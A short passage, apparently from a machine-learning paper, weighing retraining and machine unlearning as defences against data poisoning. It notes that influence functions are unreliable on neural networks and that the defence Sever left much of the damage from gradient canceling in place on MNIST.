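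Machine unlearning adjusts the trained weights directly, aiming to get the same result as retraining but with less computation. It has to estimate how the weights would differ if certain examples had been absent, which is close to the attacker's problem of predicting how poison changes the weights. Influence functions, an obvious tool for this estimate, are unreliable on neural networks. Both retraining and unlearning also require the learner to know which examples are poisoned, and on MNIST even Sever left more than half of the damage from gradient canceling in place.
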